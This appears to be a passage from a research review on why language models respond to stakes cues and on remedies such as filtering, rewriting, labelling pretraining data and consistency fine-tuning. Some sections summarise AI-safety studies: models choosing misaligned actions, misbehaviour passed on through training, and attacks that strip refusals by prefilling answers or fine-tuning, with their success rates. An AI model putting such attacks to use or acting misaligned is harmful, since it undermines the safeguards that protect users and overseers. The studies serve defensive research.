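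*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) provides the closest comparison for behaviour under pressure. The researchers gave models tasks, many of them impossible, and kept rejecting the answers. Another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, Gemma 3 27B reached at least 5 in over 70 percent of runs, while models from outside Google did so in less than 1 percent.

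To find out where this came from, Soligo and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. A base model may not respond sensibly to a chat request, so they supplied the beginning of an answer and had every model continue it. They took these beginnings from 20 frustrated replies by Gemma, cutting each reply off either early or where the emotional language started. Another model then paraphrased them so that Gemma's style wouldn't influence the result.

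The base models behaved similarly, but post-training increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. Given a beginning that was still neutral, the post-trained Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6 percent of continuations, compared with 2 percent for its base version and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. So the tendency seems to come from pretraining, and the developer's later training seems to determine how much of it users see. However, this comparison measured expressed frustration after rejected answers, not the quality of the work, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a stakes cue such as "this is very important to my career".

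### A "high-stakes" direction

One small study looked for stakes directly. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts, averaged its activations in a middle layer for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average(h, high stakes) − average(h, low stakes).

They then added or subtracted between 0.5 and 1.5 times v while the model wrote its answer. Adding it when the prompt was low-stakes made the answers more hesitant, with words such as "carefully" and "thoughtfully", and subtracting it when the prompt was high-stakes made them more directive. Larger multiples had larger effects.

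The published examples are less convincing, because the answers look more like damaged ones than careful or confident ones. Asked whether to take a 20-minute walk or do some stretching, the steered model advised thinking about long-term financial goals before buying a laptop. The title of another example is about quitting a stable job to become an artist, but the unsteered answer tells someone to leave an abusive partner. Subtracting the direction changed the answer to "Choose preference based on preference and circumstances".

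The direction might also represent something other than stakes. The high-stakes questions were about break-ups, children, jobs, relocation and investments, so they differ from a question about stretching in topic as well as stakes. The laptop answer, which discusses finances, would fit that reading. A better dataset would pair prompts that differ only in stakes, like the Tylenol prompts. Cahyono and Subramanian call this early work and say it needs further analysis across models and settings.

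*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) detected high-stakes interactions in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. This makes it more credible that models represent stakes in some form, but it doesn't show how the representation affects the answer. Neither study shows where the representation came from, since both used models that had already been through post-training.

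### How to establish the origin

The most direct way to show that the reaction to stakes cues comes from pretraining would be to find the documents that cause it. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest work, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave much more widely. The researchers looked for documents that strongly activate the internal features behind this behaviour. The models' own training corpora are not public, so they searched an open substitute. A document that strongly activates a feature may not have helped to create it, and the researchers did not have the computing budget to test this by adding or removing such documents and training again.

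An open model would remove the first obstacle. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found emotion vectors in Apertus-8B, whose training data are fully public. The main dimension along which the vectors varied correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at up to 0.76. However, they used only nine stories per emotion and did not steer the model with the vectors, so researchers would need to show that the vectors affect its behaviour before searching the training data.

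The researcher should compare how common a cue is in careful text with how common it is in careless text, as with the coins. If a cue appears in 3 of every 10,000 careful documents and 1 of every 10,000 careless ones, it triples the odds of careful work. With the numbers reversed, it would cut those odds to a third. Counting mentions of stakes is therefore not enough. Somebody also has to judge the work that accompanies each cue, which is far more laborious than searching for a phrase.

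Even a good count would show only a correlation. Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2026) searched 81.7 trillion tokens for language typical of three ways to solve mathematical problems in *Formula-One Prompting*. In a curated corpus, equation-centred language appeared 3.79 times as often as step-by-step narration and 121 times as often as code. A prompt that told models to write down the equations before solving beat step-by-step prompting by 5.76 percentage points on average and code-based prompting by 8.42. The three methods rank in the same order by performance as by frequency, but this would happen by chance one time in six. Nitarach and colleagues call the evidence correlational and make no claim about the mechanism.

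To test causation, a researcher has to change the training text. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for simple facts in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared some facts, then trained existing models further, changing only the last four blocks of layers. A "dose" from 0 to 1 controlled how much more often one shared fact appeared with one person than with the other, and a second fact had the opposite imbalance. They then measured how far each fact shifted the model's preference towards the person that fact had appeared with more often.

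| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.25 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 0.75 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 |

The preference increased with the dose in all three models, though about ten times as steeply in Ministral 3 as in Llama 3.2. Because the facts and people were fictional, the models could not have learned the associations earlier. The steady rise is also harder to explain away than a single difference between two conditions.

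The same design could test where the reaction to stakes comes from. A researcher would invent two cues that mean nothing to the model, such as references to two fictional review boards, and place them before worked solutions. At dose 0, both cues would precede equal shares of careful and careless solutions. At dose 1, one cue would always precede careful solutions and the other careless ones. The total number of each kind would stay the same, so the model's general skill shouldn't change. The researcher would then test the model on new problems with each cue and with none, put every version through identical post-training, and repeat the test. A second set of runs could vary the post-training instead, rewarding longer and more cautious replies whenever one of the cues appears.

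Researchers need to test models both before and after post-training, because post-training can reverse their ranking. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned option in 51 percent of test questions, against 45 percent for the ordinary model. After identical post-training, it chose that option less often than the ordinary model did. A researcher who tested at only one stage would have either expected a worse assistant, based on the base models' results, or concluded from the finished assistants' results that the documents made the model safer.

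If the reaction to an invented cue grew as the cue appeared in more of the training text, and survived post-training, that would show that human text could produce stakes-sensitivity in the same way. It would not show that human text did so in current models. To test that, a researcher would have to find real stakes cues in an open corpus, break their link with careful or careless work, and train the model again. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip. But they got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by changing only the final tenth of base-model training, so a first trial on stakes could start from an existing checkpoint.

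## Cleaning, rewriting or labelling the pretraining data

A developer may trace a model's reaction to cues about stakes back to pretraining text in which careful work and talk of consequences often appear together. The developer can then filter out the documents or tokens that cause the reaction, rewrite them, or add labels that identify the kind of text to the model.

Researchers have tried cleaning, rewriting and labelling pretraining data, but for other problems, such as medical knowledge, misbehaving AI and general test scores. None of their experiments measured how a model reacts to a stakes cue, so any conclusions about stakes-sensitivity are inferences from results on other traits.

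### Filtering out a subject

Filtering is most promising when the developer can specify exactly what to remove. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models with knowledge of biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to learn those subjects.

They filtered individual tokens because a farming article may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and a document-level filter must either discard the article or keep the sentence. To find the medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. A language model picked out the features related to medicine, and about 600 remained after quality checks. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features.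 Its neighbours then also counted if they activated at least one, so the procedure would mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running this procedure on a whole corpus would cost far too much, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample of 8.2 million tokens and trained a small classifier on them. During pretraining, the language model either reads the medical tokens without learning to predict them or sees a placeholder instead.

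Running the classifier takes little compute compared with training the model. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes two. The classifier has fewer than half a billion parameters, so running it adds at most about 8 percent to the compute needed to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and well under 1 percent for a model with 100 billion.

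At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, an ordinary model would need only 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained with medical tokens replaced. It would need about 1/30 of the computation to match a model trained with whole documents filtered out. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering also slightly reduced their performance in biology, but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

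Classifier errors matter a lot. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, the first few extra errors caused most of the damage. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly medical, but this also makes the model worse at other subjects.

### Why stakes are harder to filter than medicine

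A sentence about a catheter is medical wherever it appears, but the tendency for a sentence about losing a job to predict a sloppy proof isn't located in any particular token. The developer wants to remove that tendency, though the sentence and the proof can both be useful training text.

It is more sensible to thin out one combination of stakes and writing quality, until mentions of stakes no longer predict careful work, than to delete every mention of stakes or all careless writing. The model needs mentions of stakes to learn when an error is serious, so that it asks for an infant's weight before discussing a dose. Deleting all careless writing would remove a large part of the web, along with most examples of what mistakes look like.

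Suppose a corpus contains five million careful and five million careless documents, and a certain cue appears in 1,500 of the careful ones and 500 of the careless ones. The cue then triples the odds that a document is careful. Deleting 1,000 of the careful documents that contain the cue would make those odds even and remove only 0.01% of the corpus.

But the developer needs a judge to tell careful documents from careless ones. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time would label 1,300 of the 2,000 documents careful and 700 careless. To balance them, the developer would delete 600 of those labelled careful, about 554 of them correctly labelled. The developer would then count 700 of each, but the real split would be 946 careful and 454 careless, so the cue would still double the odds of careful work. The developer would also have to repeat this for "my boss is furious", "we ship tonight"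 and every other way of saying that something matters.

Experiments on later stages of training give some idea of how filters handle traits that aren't tied to particular words. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a student model that picked up bad behaviour from the teacher model guiding its training. A filter removed the student's misaligned or incoherent answers, 15 to 20 percent of the total, before the student could learn from them, but the student still picked up the behaviour. A Llama student misbehaved in 39.6 percent of tests with the filter and 39.3 percent without it.

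Filters that look for offensive text can also miss harmful data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model to assert things it believes to be false can make it misbehave more broadly. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 percent of any of the false-fact datasets, because the text contained nothing offensive.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by predicting how training on the data will affect a model, instead of judging the data by how it looks. On 1,000 ordinary chat examples that had already passed moderation, this filter did best or tied for best on four models in a multiple-choice test. In a separate audit of GPT-4.1, its advantage over no filtering was within the margin of error. Even if the method works on a dataset this small, a pretraining corpus is many millions of times larger.

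Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument that is hard to get right when the developer wants to shape behaviour instead of removing a capability. One of their results suggests why. They could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, and models that had seen placeholders refused about twice as often as an unfiltered one. They think this was easy because medical words were unfamiliar to the models, which only had to detect that unfamiliarity. Toxic text, like careless work, consists mostly of familiar words, and earlier studies found that models which had seen little toxic text were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford nevertheless expect their results to extend to vaguer traits, including misalignment.

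### Removing documents or adding them

Tice and colleagues tried filtering on one such trait, an AI's tendency to misbehave, and compared it with adding text. For one model, they used a list of forbidden terms to remove writing about AI, including fiction about evil machines. This removed 9.3 percent of the main corpus, which they replaced by repeating other documents. For another model, they removed nothing and added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1 percent of the training text. These documents ranged from news articles to film plots. In them, an AI in a high-stakes situation takes the good option, often after considering the bad one.

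The researchers then gave the base models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions each and counted how often they chose the misaligned one.

| Training text | Scenarios used to write the added documents (%) | Other scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45 | 40 |
| Writing about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

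Adding 1 percent did far more than removing 9 percent. The added documents were based on the questions in the first set, so a good score there could have come from something close to memorisation. But the improvement on the other scenarios, shown in the last column, was about as large.

Much of the effect survived post-training. Tice and colleagues trained every model on the same set of about two million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons of answers. Afterwards, when a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained with the good documents chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

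The side effects were modest. Average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49 percent to between 45 and 47, though Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the drop may be due to chance. When the documents were added only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, the model made misaligned choices 15 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13 percent when they were included throughout.

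The experiment makes it credible that pretraining text can set a default that ordinary post-training doesn't erase. It also suggests another remedy for stakes-sensitivity, adding documents in which someone does routine work carefully even when little depends on it. But the experiment targeted how an AI behaves, which is convenient because the documents can name the character they describe and the test can address the model as that character. The test also measured choices between two described actions, and a model that prefers "check the figures" to "skip the check" may still add up a column wrongly. Finally, the added documents did not stop training on narrow bad behaviour from making a model misbehave broadly.

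Other researchers apply similar methods to other traits. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents with question-and-answer pairs as ways of teaching models compassion for animals. One model was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens from documents and the other on only 0.19 million from question-and-answer pairs, so an advantage for documents could come from the larger amount of data.

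In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust such defaults are in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a trading company whose dispatcher can either follow a charter of rules or choose the most profitable crew. They first trained a base model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

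They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2 percent) changed to favour profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter 13 percent of the time. It could still recite the rules, and it stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before.

Rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated also transferred poorly. For two such rules, training on text about the charter raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. Tice and colleagues' effect may have lasted because their post-training contained little that related to the risks they tested. For stakes-sensitivity, a developer might fix the corpus so that plain requests get full care, then undo the fix with a small number of preference ratings that reward extra thoroughness only when a request sounds serious.

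### Rewriting, and inserting reflections

A developer can have a language model rewrite each problematic document in a corpus, which keeps facts that would be lost if a filter deleted the document. In the case of stakes, the model could remove the mention of consequences from some careful documents, or add one to careless documents, until such mentions no longer predicted whether a document was careful. Rewriting would depend on the same fallible judgement about which documents are careful, and it might leave the model's verbal habits in every document it changed.

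Labelling or rewriting the pretraining data would also take a lot of computing. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used an eight-billion-parameter model to write a topic of two or three words for every document in a corpus. This took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as pretraining the paper's 1.6-billion-parameter model. Rewriting whole documents would take much more, so a developer would want to rewrite only a small selection.

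*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that even a perfectly clean corpus would not be enough, because a model can combine harmless statements into harmful conclusions. The paper demonstrates this with an artificial world of drugs and their effects. In that world, "Drug B leads to heart failure" is allowed because patients need to know about side effects, but "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" is not, because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure. A model that has learned the first statement can work out the second if it has also seen harmless statements in both directions, from drug to effect and from effect to drug.

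Li, Tang and colleagues trained small models on several versions of this world and taught them to refuse harmful requests. They then attacked the models either by supplying the first word of the answer or by fine-tuning them on harmless data, which can weaken refusals.

The first attack succeeded 30.6 percent of the time and the second 43.2 percent when the forbidden statements were removed. The success rates were 43.0 and 62.0 percent when the statements were rewritten as warnings. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

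Similarly, a model might respond to a plea like "my job depends on this" even if a developer had removed every such sentence from the pretraining data. The model would still learn that aircraft manuals are more careful than forum posts, and that people lose their jobs over serious matters, and it might connect the two.

Li, Tang and colleagues propose splitting each document into passages of up to about 100 words and having a small classifier insert a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each one. An unsafe verdict also names the kind of harm, and an end-of-text marker follows it so that the model learns to stop there. Post-training uses the same format. In the artificial world, removing the forbidden statements and adding these verdicts cut the two attacks' success rates to 7.6 and 2.2 percent, and the model answered 75.0 percent of harmless questions correctly.

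They also pretrained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. The model trained on reflections throughout recognised 91 percent of unsafe responses. One trained on them only in post-training recognised 80 percent, though it raised slightly fewer false alarms. The protection depends on two precautions that the model's provider takes, but that anyone who downloads an open model can leave out. The provider mixes a few of the original post-training examples into any later fine-tuning data and makes every answer start with a reflection. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the model complied with 7.0 percent of harmful requests with both precautions and 79.5 percent with neither.

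A version of this method aimed at careful work would insert labels such as "contains an error" into the text. That could teach a model to notice its own mistakes whether or not the user mentions a job. But errors in a proof or a summary are much harder to detect than violent passages, and a classifier that often mislabelled text would teach the model to trust wrong labels.

### Labels for most of training, then a cooldown

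These verdicts are labels that come after the text, whereas metadata conditioning puts the label first so that the model can use it to predict the text. Gao and colleagues used the name of each document's source website, which requires no extra labelling because most web corpora already record it.

Gao and colleagues began every document with this label for the first 90 percent of training, and scored the model only on its predictions of the document, not of the label. They left the labels out for the last 10 percent, which they call the cooldown. Without the cooldown, the model comes to depend on the labels. A model trained with labels throughout averaged 50.3 percent on ten tests when the prompts had none, compared with 55.7 percent for an ordinary model. With the cooldown, the average was 56.7 percent.

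The model trained on labelled data needed 160 billion tokens to reach 56.7 percent, a third fewer than the 240 billion an ordinary model needed. With the same amount of training, it scored only one point higher, based on a single run of each model.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found a larger saving, with labelled models needing 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. This held when the label was a full web address and when it was a two-digit score for how educational the page was. Rounding the score to three levels gave no gain, and neither did combining scores with addresses. Fan and colleagues left the label off 10 percent of the text throughout training instead of using a cooldown. At the end of training the advantage was again small, with averages of 47.7 percent for addresses and 47.3 for scores, against 46.7 for the ordinary model.

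Labels can help a model even if they mean nothing to a reader. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7 percent, so the model apparently benefits from knowing which documents belong together. Developers of large models already label their data. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes labels for content type, language, domain and source.

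These labels were meant to make training more efficient. Whether they could also reduce stakes-sensitivity depends on who supplies them when someone uses the model. Take a label q that says whether the author worked carefully. By the same reasoning as with the coins, an ideal predictor gives the continuation x of a prompt s the probability

p(x | s) = Σ p(x | s, q) p(q | s),

where the sum runs over both values of q. Suppose careful authors mention the loss in 90 percent of their summaries and careless ones in 50 percent. If a plain request leaves the model undecided between them, the loss appears in 70 percent of summaries. A cue that triples the odds of a careful author raises this to 80 percent. But if the software puts the label "careful" before every request, the figure is 90 percent with or without the cue, provided that careful authors themselves don't react to it.

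Without a label, the model has to infer q from the wording again, and the ten-point gap returns. The cooldown therefore lets plain prompts work, but the results still depend on how they are worded. To remove that dependence, the developer has to supply the label every time, perhaps in the system prompt, or use post-training to make careful work the default.

Labels still have an effect after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues put various web addresses before questions from a commonsense test, without worked examples. The model scored 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 percent with no address, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Users who find out about such a label gain a rather effective new prompt trick.

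### Labels and short requests

The cooldown may not be enough for people who write very little. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*, using artificial languages whose latent factor they knew exactly. Each sequence of symbols followed one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half of the training sequences carried a label that revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of an unlabelled sequence and counted how often the models completed it grammatically.

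| Choices revealed by the label | 5-token prompt (%) | 10 tokens (%) | 25 tokens (%) | 50 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

The models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely with five tokens, but with 25, most of the labelled models did better than the unlabelled one.

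The formula above explains this. The model has to infer the label from the prompt, p(q | s), and then continue the text given the label, p(x | s, q). Training with labels makes the second task easier to learn but gives the model less practice at the first, because the label is already supplied. This does no harm when the prompt is long, since a long prompt reveals the grammar anyway. But when Higuchi and colleagues tried to identify the grammar from the models' internal states after five tokens, they did no better than chance for the models trained on detailed labels.

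All four models had nearly the same average error in predicting the next token, both overall and at each position in the sequence. A developer who tracked only this error during training would not notice the problem.

Like the five-token prompt, a one-line question reveals the subject but little about the kind of answer the person wants. If labels make a model worse at inferring this from slight evidence, plain requests will get worse answers. Users who add a role, a purpose or a story about their career will supply the missing evidence and benefit from the labels. That would make prompt tricks more useful, which is the opposite of what the developer wanted.

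The danger may be smaller in practice. Artificial grammars are much simpler than English, and Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled sequences throughout, with no cooldown at the end. A chatbot's system prompt also gives the model many more than five tokens of context. But Gao and colleagues' results don't settle this, because their main tests used long prompts with five worked examples in each, and they didn't study post-training. A developer who uses labels should compare the finished model with an unlabelled one on single-line requests.

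A newer design, described in *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), moves the label out of the user's text and into a separate channel, which the part of the model that writes text can read but not change. The paper points out that in an ordinary model, whoever writes the prompt controls what kind of text the model infers it is reading. A few sentences in the style of Reddit, the discussion site, could be enough to produce Reddit-like answers. The labels come from 844 groups of features and describe each short stretch of text, so they can change within a document. The three-billion-parameter version resisted prompts designed to override the labels better than comparable open models resisted attempts to override their instructions.

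With such a channel, a developer could in principle set "careful" once and leave it on, whatever the user said about the stakes. The developer would have to train a new model from scratch, and the 844 groups would have to include a feature for careful work. When nobody sets the channel, the model fills it in by predicting the next passage's features from the text so far, so the user's wording can influence the answer again.

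## Fine-tuning so that different wordings get the same answer

Fine-tuning lets a developer reduce a model's sensitivity to wording without pretraining a new one. The basic method is to write several templates for each task, put the same questions into all of them, and train the model to give the right answer each time. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) shows how much such templates can differ. One begins "Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative", followed by "My view of the movie screen was blocked because..." and two possible causes, a couple whispering in the row behind and a tall person sitting in front. Another lists the causes first and puts the unfinished sentence last, but the right answer is still the tall person.

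If T₁, …, T_k are the templates for a question x with the answer y, training lowers the average of

−log p(y | Tₗ(x))

over all questions and templates. Nothing in this formula compares one wording with another. A model that answered correctly with every template would also be consistent, but in practice a model learns some templates better than others. Researchers have therefore added terms that reward consistency directly.

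### Rewarding consistency directly

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, wanted voice assistants to understand a request such as "wake me up at five am this week" however people phrased it, and even if the speech recogniser misheard a word. Their method, PPCL, gives the model a clean request and an altered copy, and lowers

L = λ₁L_C + λ₂L_P + λ₃L_JS.

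L_C is the ordinary loss on the clean request, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. L_P is the same loss on the altered copy. L_JS measures how much the model's predictions for the two versions differ, and the three λs are weights that the developer chooses. Let p and q be the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token after the two versions, and let m be their average. The difference is then the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

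JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m),

averaged over the tokens of the answer. For paraphrases, where the lengths may not match, Qiang and colleagues average the predictions over all tokens first and then compare the two averages.

Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the model gives it a probability of 90 percent after the clean request and 60 percent after the altered one. The divergence is about 0.063. It would be zero if the two predictions matched, even if both gave "yes" only 10 percent, so the other two terms are there to keep the model correct as well as consistent.

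In the original trial, models did worse on altered requests, both at recognising what the user wanted and at picking out details such as the time. PPCL recovered 59 percent of the lost performance on the first task and 69 percent on the second. It also worked better than adding altered requests to the training data, with a tenth as many of them.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, worked on the model's hidden states instead. Their method, CoIN, is meant to counter the drift that Liu and Chu found between the states for equivalent prompts. It takes an instruction with an input and its answer, and pairs it with a "positive" example that has the same input and answer but a paraphrased instruction. The "negative" examples keep the original instruction but have a different input and answer. CoIN adds this term to the ordinary loss:

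−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ)) ].

Here h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states for the original, the positive and a negative, and the sum runs over the negatives. Cosine similarity, written sim, equals 1 when two states point in the same direction. τ is 0.05, so small differences in similarity change the term a lot. If the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the original and a single negative has 0.8, the term is 0.13. If both have a similarity of 0.9, the term rises to 0.69.

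The negative examples stop the model from making all its hidden states alike. Yan and colleagues gave each one the same instruction as the original prompt, because prompts from different tasks already had quite different hidden states and contrasting them taught the model little. On Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, CoIN improved accuracy by an average of 2.5 percent over further ordinary training on the same data. The researchers trained the model only on paraphrases, but it also better handled misspellings, substituted words and random characters at the end of the instruction.

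### A comparison under equal conditions

These two results came from different models, tasks and baselines. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested both methods under the same conditions, on Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They started from base models, so no earlier instruction training could affect the results. They trained on 48 datasets, including question answering, summaries and film reviews, and tested on 11 datasets with kinds of task not seen in training, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another.

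They also varied how the training data were grouped. A model learns from a batch of examples at a time, and each update follows the average of the changes that the examples in the batch call for. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared four ways of filling the batches:

- Single template: each dataset has one template throughout, as in ordinary instruction fine-tuning.
- All shuffled: questions and templates are mixed at random.
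- All in one batch: every wording of a question goes into the same batch.
- One at a time: each batch has only one template, and the same questions come back in other batches with the other templates.

The table gives the average score over all templates and then the score with the worst template. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the reference answer.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B |
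|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
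| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

Training on several templates clearly helped the small models. With one template per batch, the worst-template score of Llama3.2-1B rose from 0.210 to 0.363. When Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the same model five times as long on a single template, its worst-template score reached only 0.242, so the extra updates that come with more templates don't fully explain the gain.

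The extra terms rarely justified their complexity. CoIN had the best average on Qwen3-8B, but on the other models neither method reliably beat the best way of filling batches. Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend trying one template per batch or full shuffling first. Their case against putting all wordings in one batch is weaker than they suggest, because on both small models that scheme had the highest worst-template score, though its best-template score was somewhat lower.

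On Llama3.1-8B, almost every method that trained on several templates lowered the score on the worst template. After single-template training, this model was already the least sensitive to wording of the four models, so it had less to gain.

After training, prompt spread (the gap between the best and worst templates) was still 40 to 57 percent of the average score. Going by the raw scores, single-template training is at the upper end of that range and putting all wordings in one batch is at the lower end. Some of the gap would probably disappear with more test questions. One of the 11 datasets has 56 questions and 15 templates. If every template gave the right answer 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, luck alone would put the best and worst about 20 points apart. The effect is smaller because the templates share the same questions, but comparing only the best and worst templates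 still exaggerates the gap.

### Why the extra terms did not carry over

Both methods did roughly what they were designed to do during training. CoIN separated equivalent prompts from different ones far better than any other method, with a difference in similarity of 0.74 to 0.79, against at most 0.06 for the rest. But it uses the hidden state at the end of the correct answer, which doesn't exist yet when a user asks a question. At the end of the prompt alone, CoIN's advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best of the simpler schemes.

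In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis that covers the same methods in more depth, Sadrieh (2026) tried moving the term to the end of the prompt on the two small models. This raised the separation there to 0.61, but the average score barely changed on Llama3.2-1B and fell by 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B. So making the hidden states for equivalent prompts similar doesn't by itself make the answers better or more stable.

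With PPCL, consistency on familiar tasks did not extend to new ones. On the training tasks, Llama3.2-1B's divergence between templates was 0.024 with PPCL, slightly below the 0.032 with shuffled batches. On the unseen tasks, it was 0.088 with PPCL, the highest of any method. Either CoIN or single-template training had the lowest divergence, depending on where in the text Sadrieh and Štefánik measured it, but single-template training also had the lowest average score on this model. Low divergence on a new task is therefore a poor sign of quality.

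These results don't show that the whole approach fails. Sadrieh and Štefánik used CoIN's original settings without tuning them, and tuned the weight of PPCL's penalty only on the small models. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, report that a different consistency method improved accuracy and agreement on prompt formats left out of training. The method takes a majority vote over the model's own answers to different wordings and trains the other wordings towards the winning answer, so it doesn't need to be given correct answers. However, new formats are an easier test than new tasks. And if a model gives the same wrong answer to six of ten wordings of a question, the method will train it towards that answer on the other four.

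### When templates pull in different directions

Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the differences between batch schemes to conflicts between gradients. A gradient shows how the loss changes when each parameter moves, and so which way training should move it. Suppose a model has only two parameters. To improve on either template A or template B, training should raise the first parameter by 2. But it should raise the second by 1 for template A and lower it by 1 for template B.

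| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | +2 | +1 |
| Template B | +2 | −1 |
| Average | +2 | 0 |

Averaging the two updates keeps the change that both templates need and loses the rest. The updates conflict on half of the parameters, even though they point broadly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.6.

The real models looked rather similar. When all wordings of a question were in one batch, the gradients for different templates had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54. At least two templates produced gradients with opposite signs for 57 percent of the trained parameters in Llama3.2-1B and 64 percent in Llama3.1-8B, and averaging cancelled 17 to 20 percent of the gradients' size. The gradients conflicted most in the early layers, which stay closest to the literal text of the prompt.

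Those percentages make the conflict between templates look worse than it is. A parameter counts as soon as any two templates disagree, so the share grows with the number of templates. If five templates pulled each parameter in random directions, the share would be 94 percent. Different questions also pull parameters in different directions, so a fair baseline would be the conflict between two sets of questions in the same template.

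The explanation also has a gap, because the conflict alone doesn't show why one template per batch should do better. In the small example, applying template A's update and then template B's moves the parameters by +4 and 0, the same as two averaged updates would. Putting the templates in separate batches spreads the conflict over time without removing it. In real training the two totals can differ, because each update changes the next gradient.

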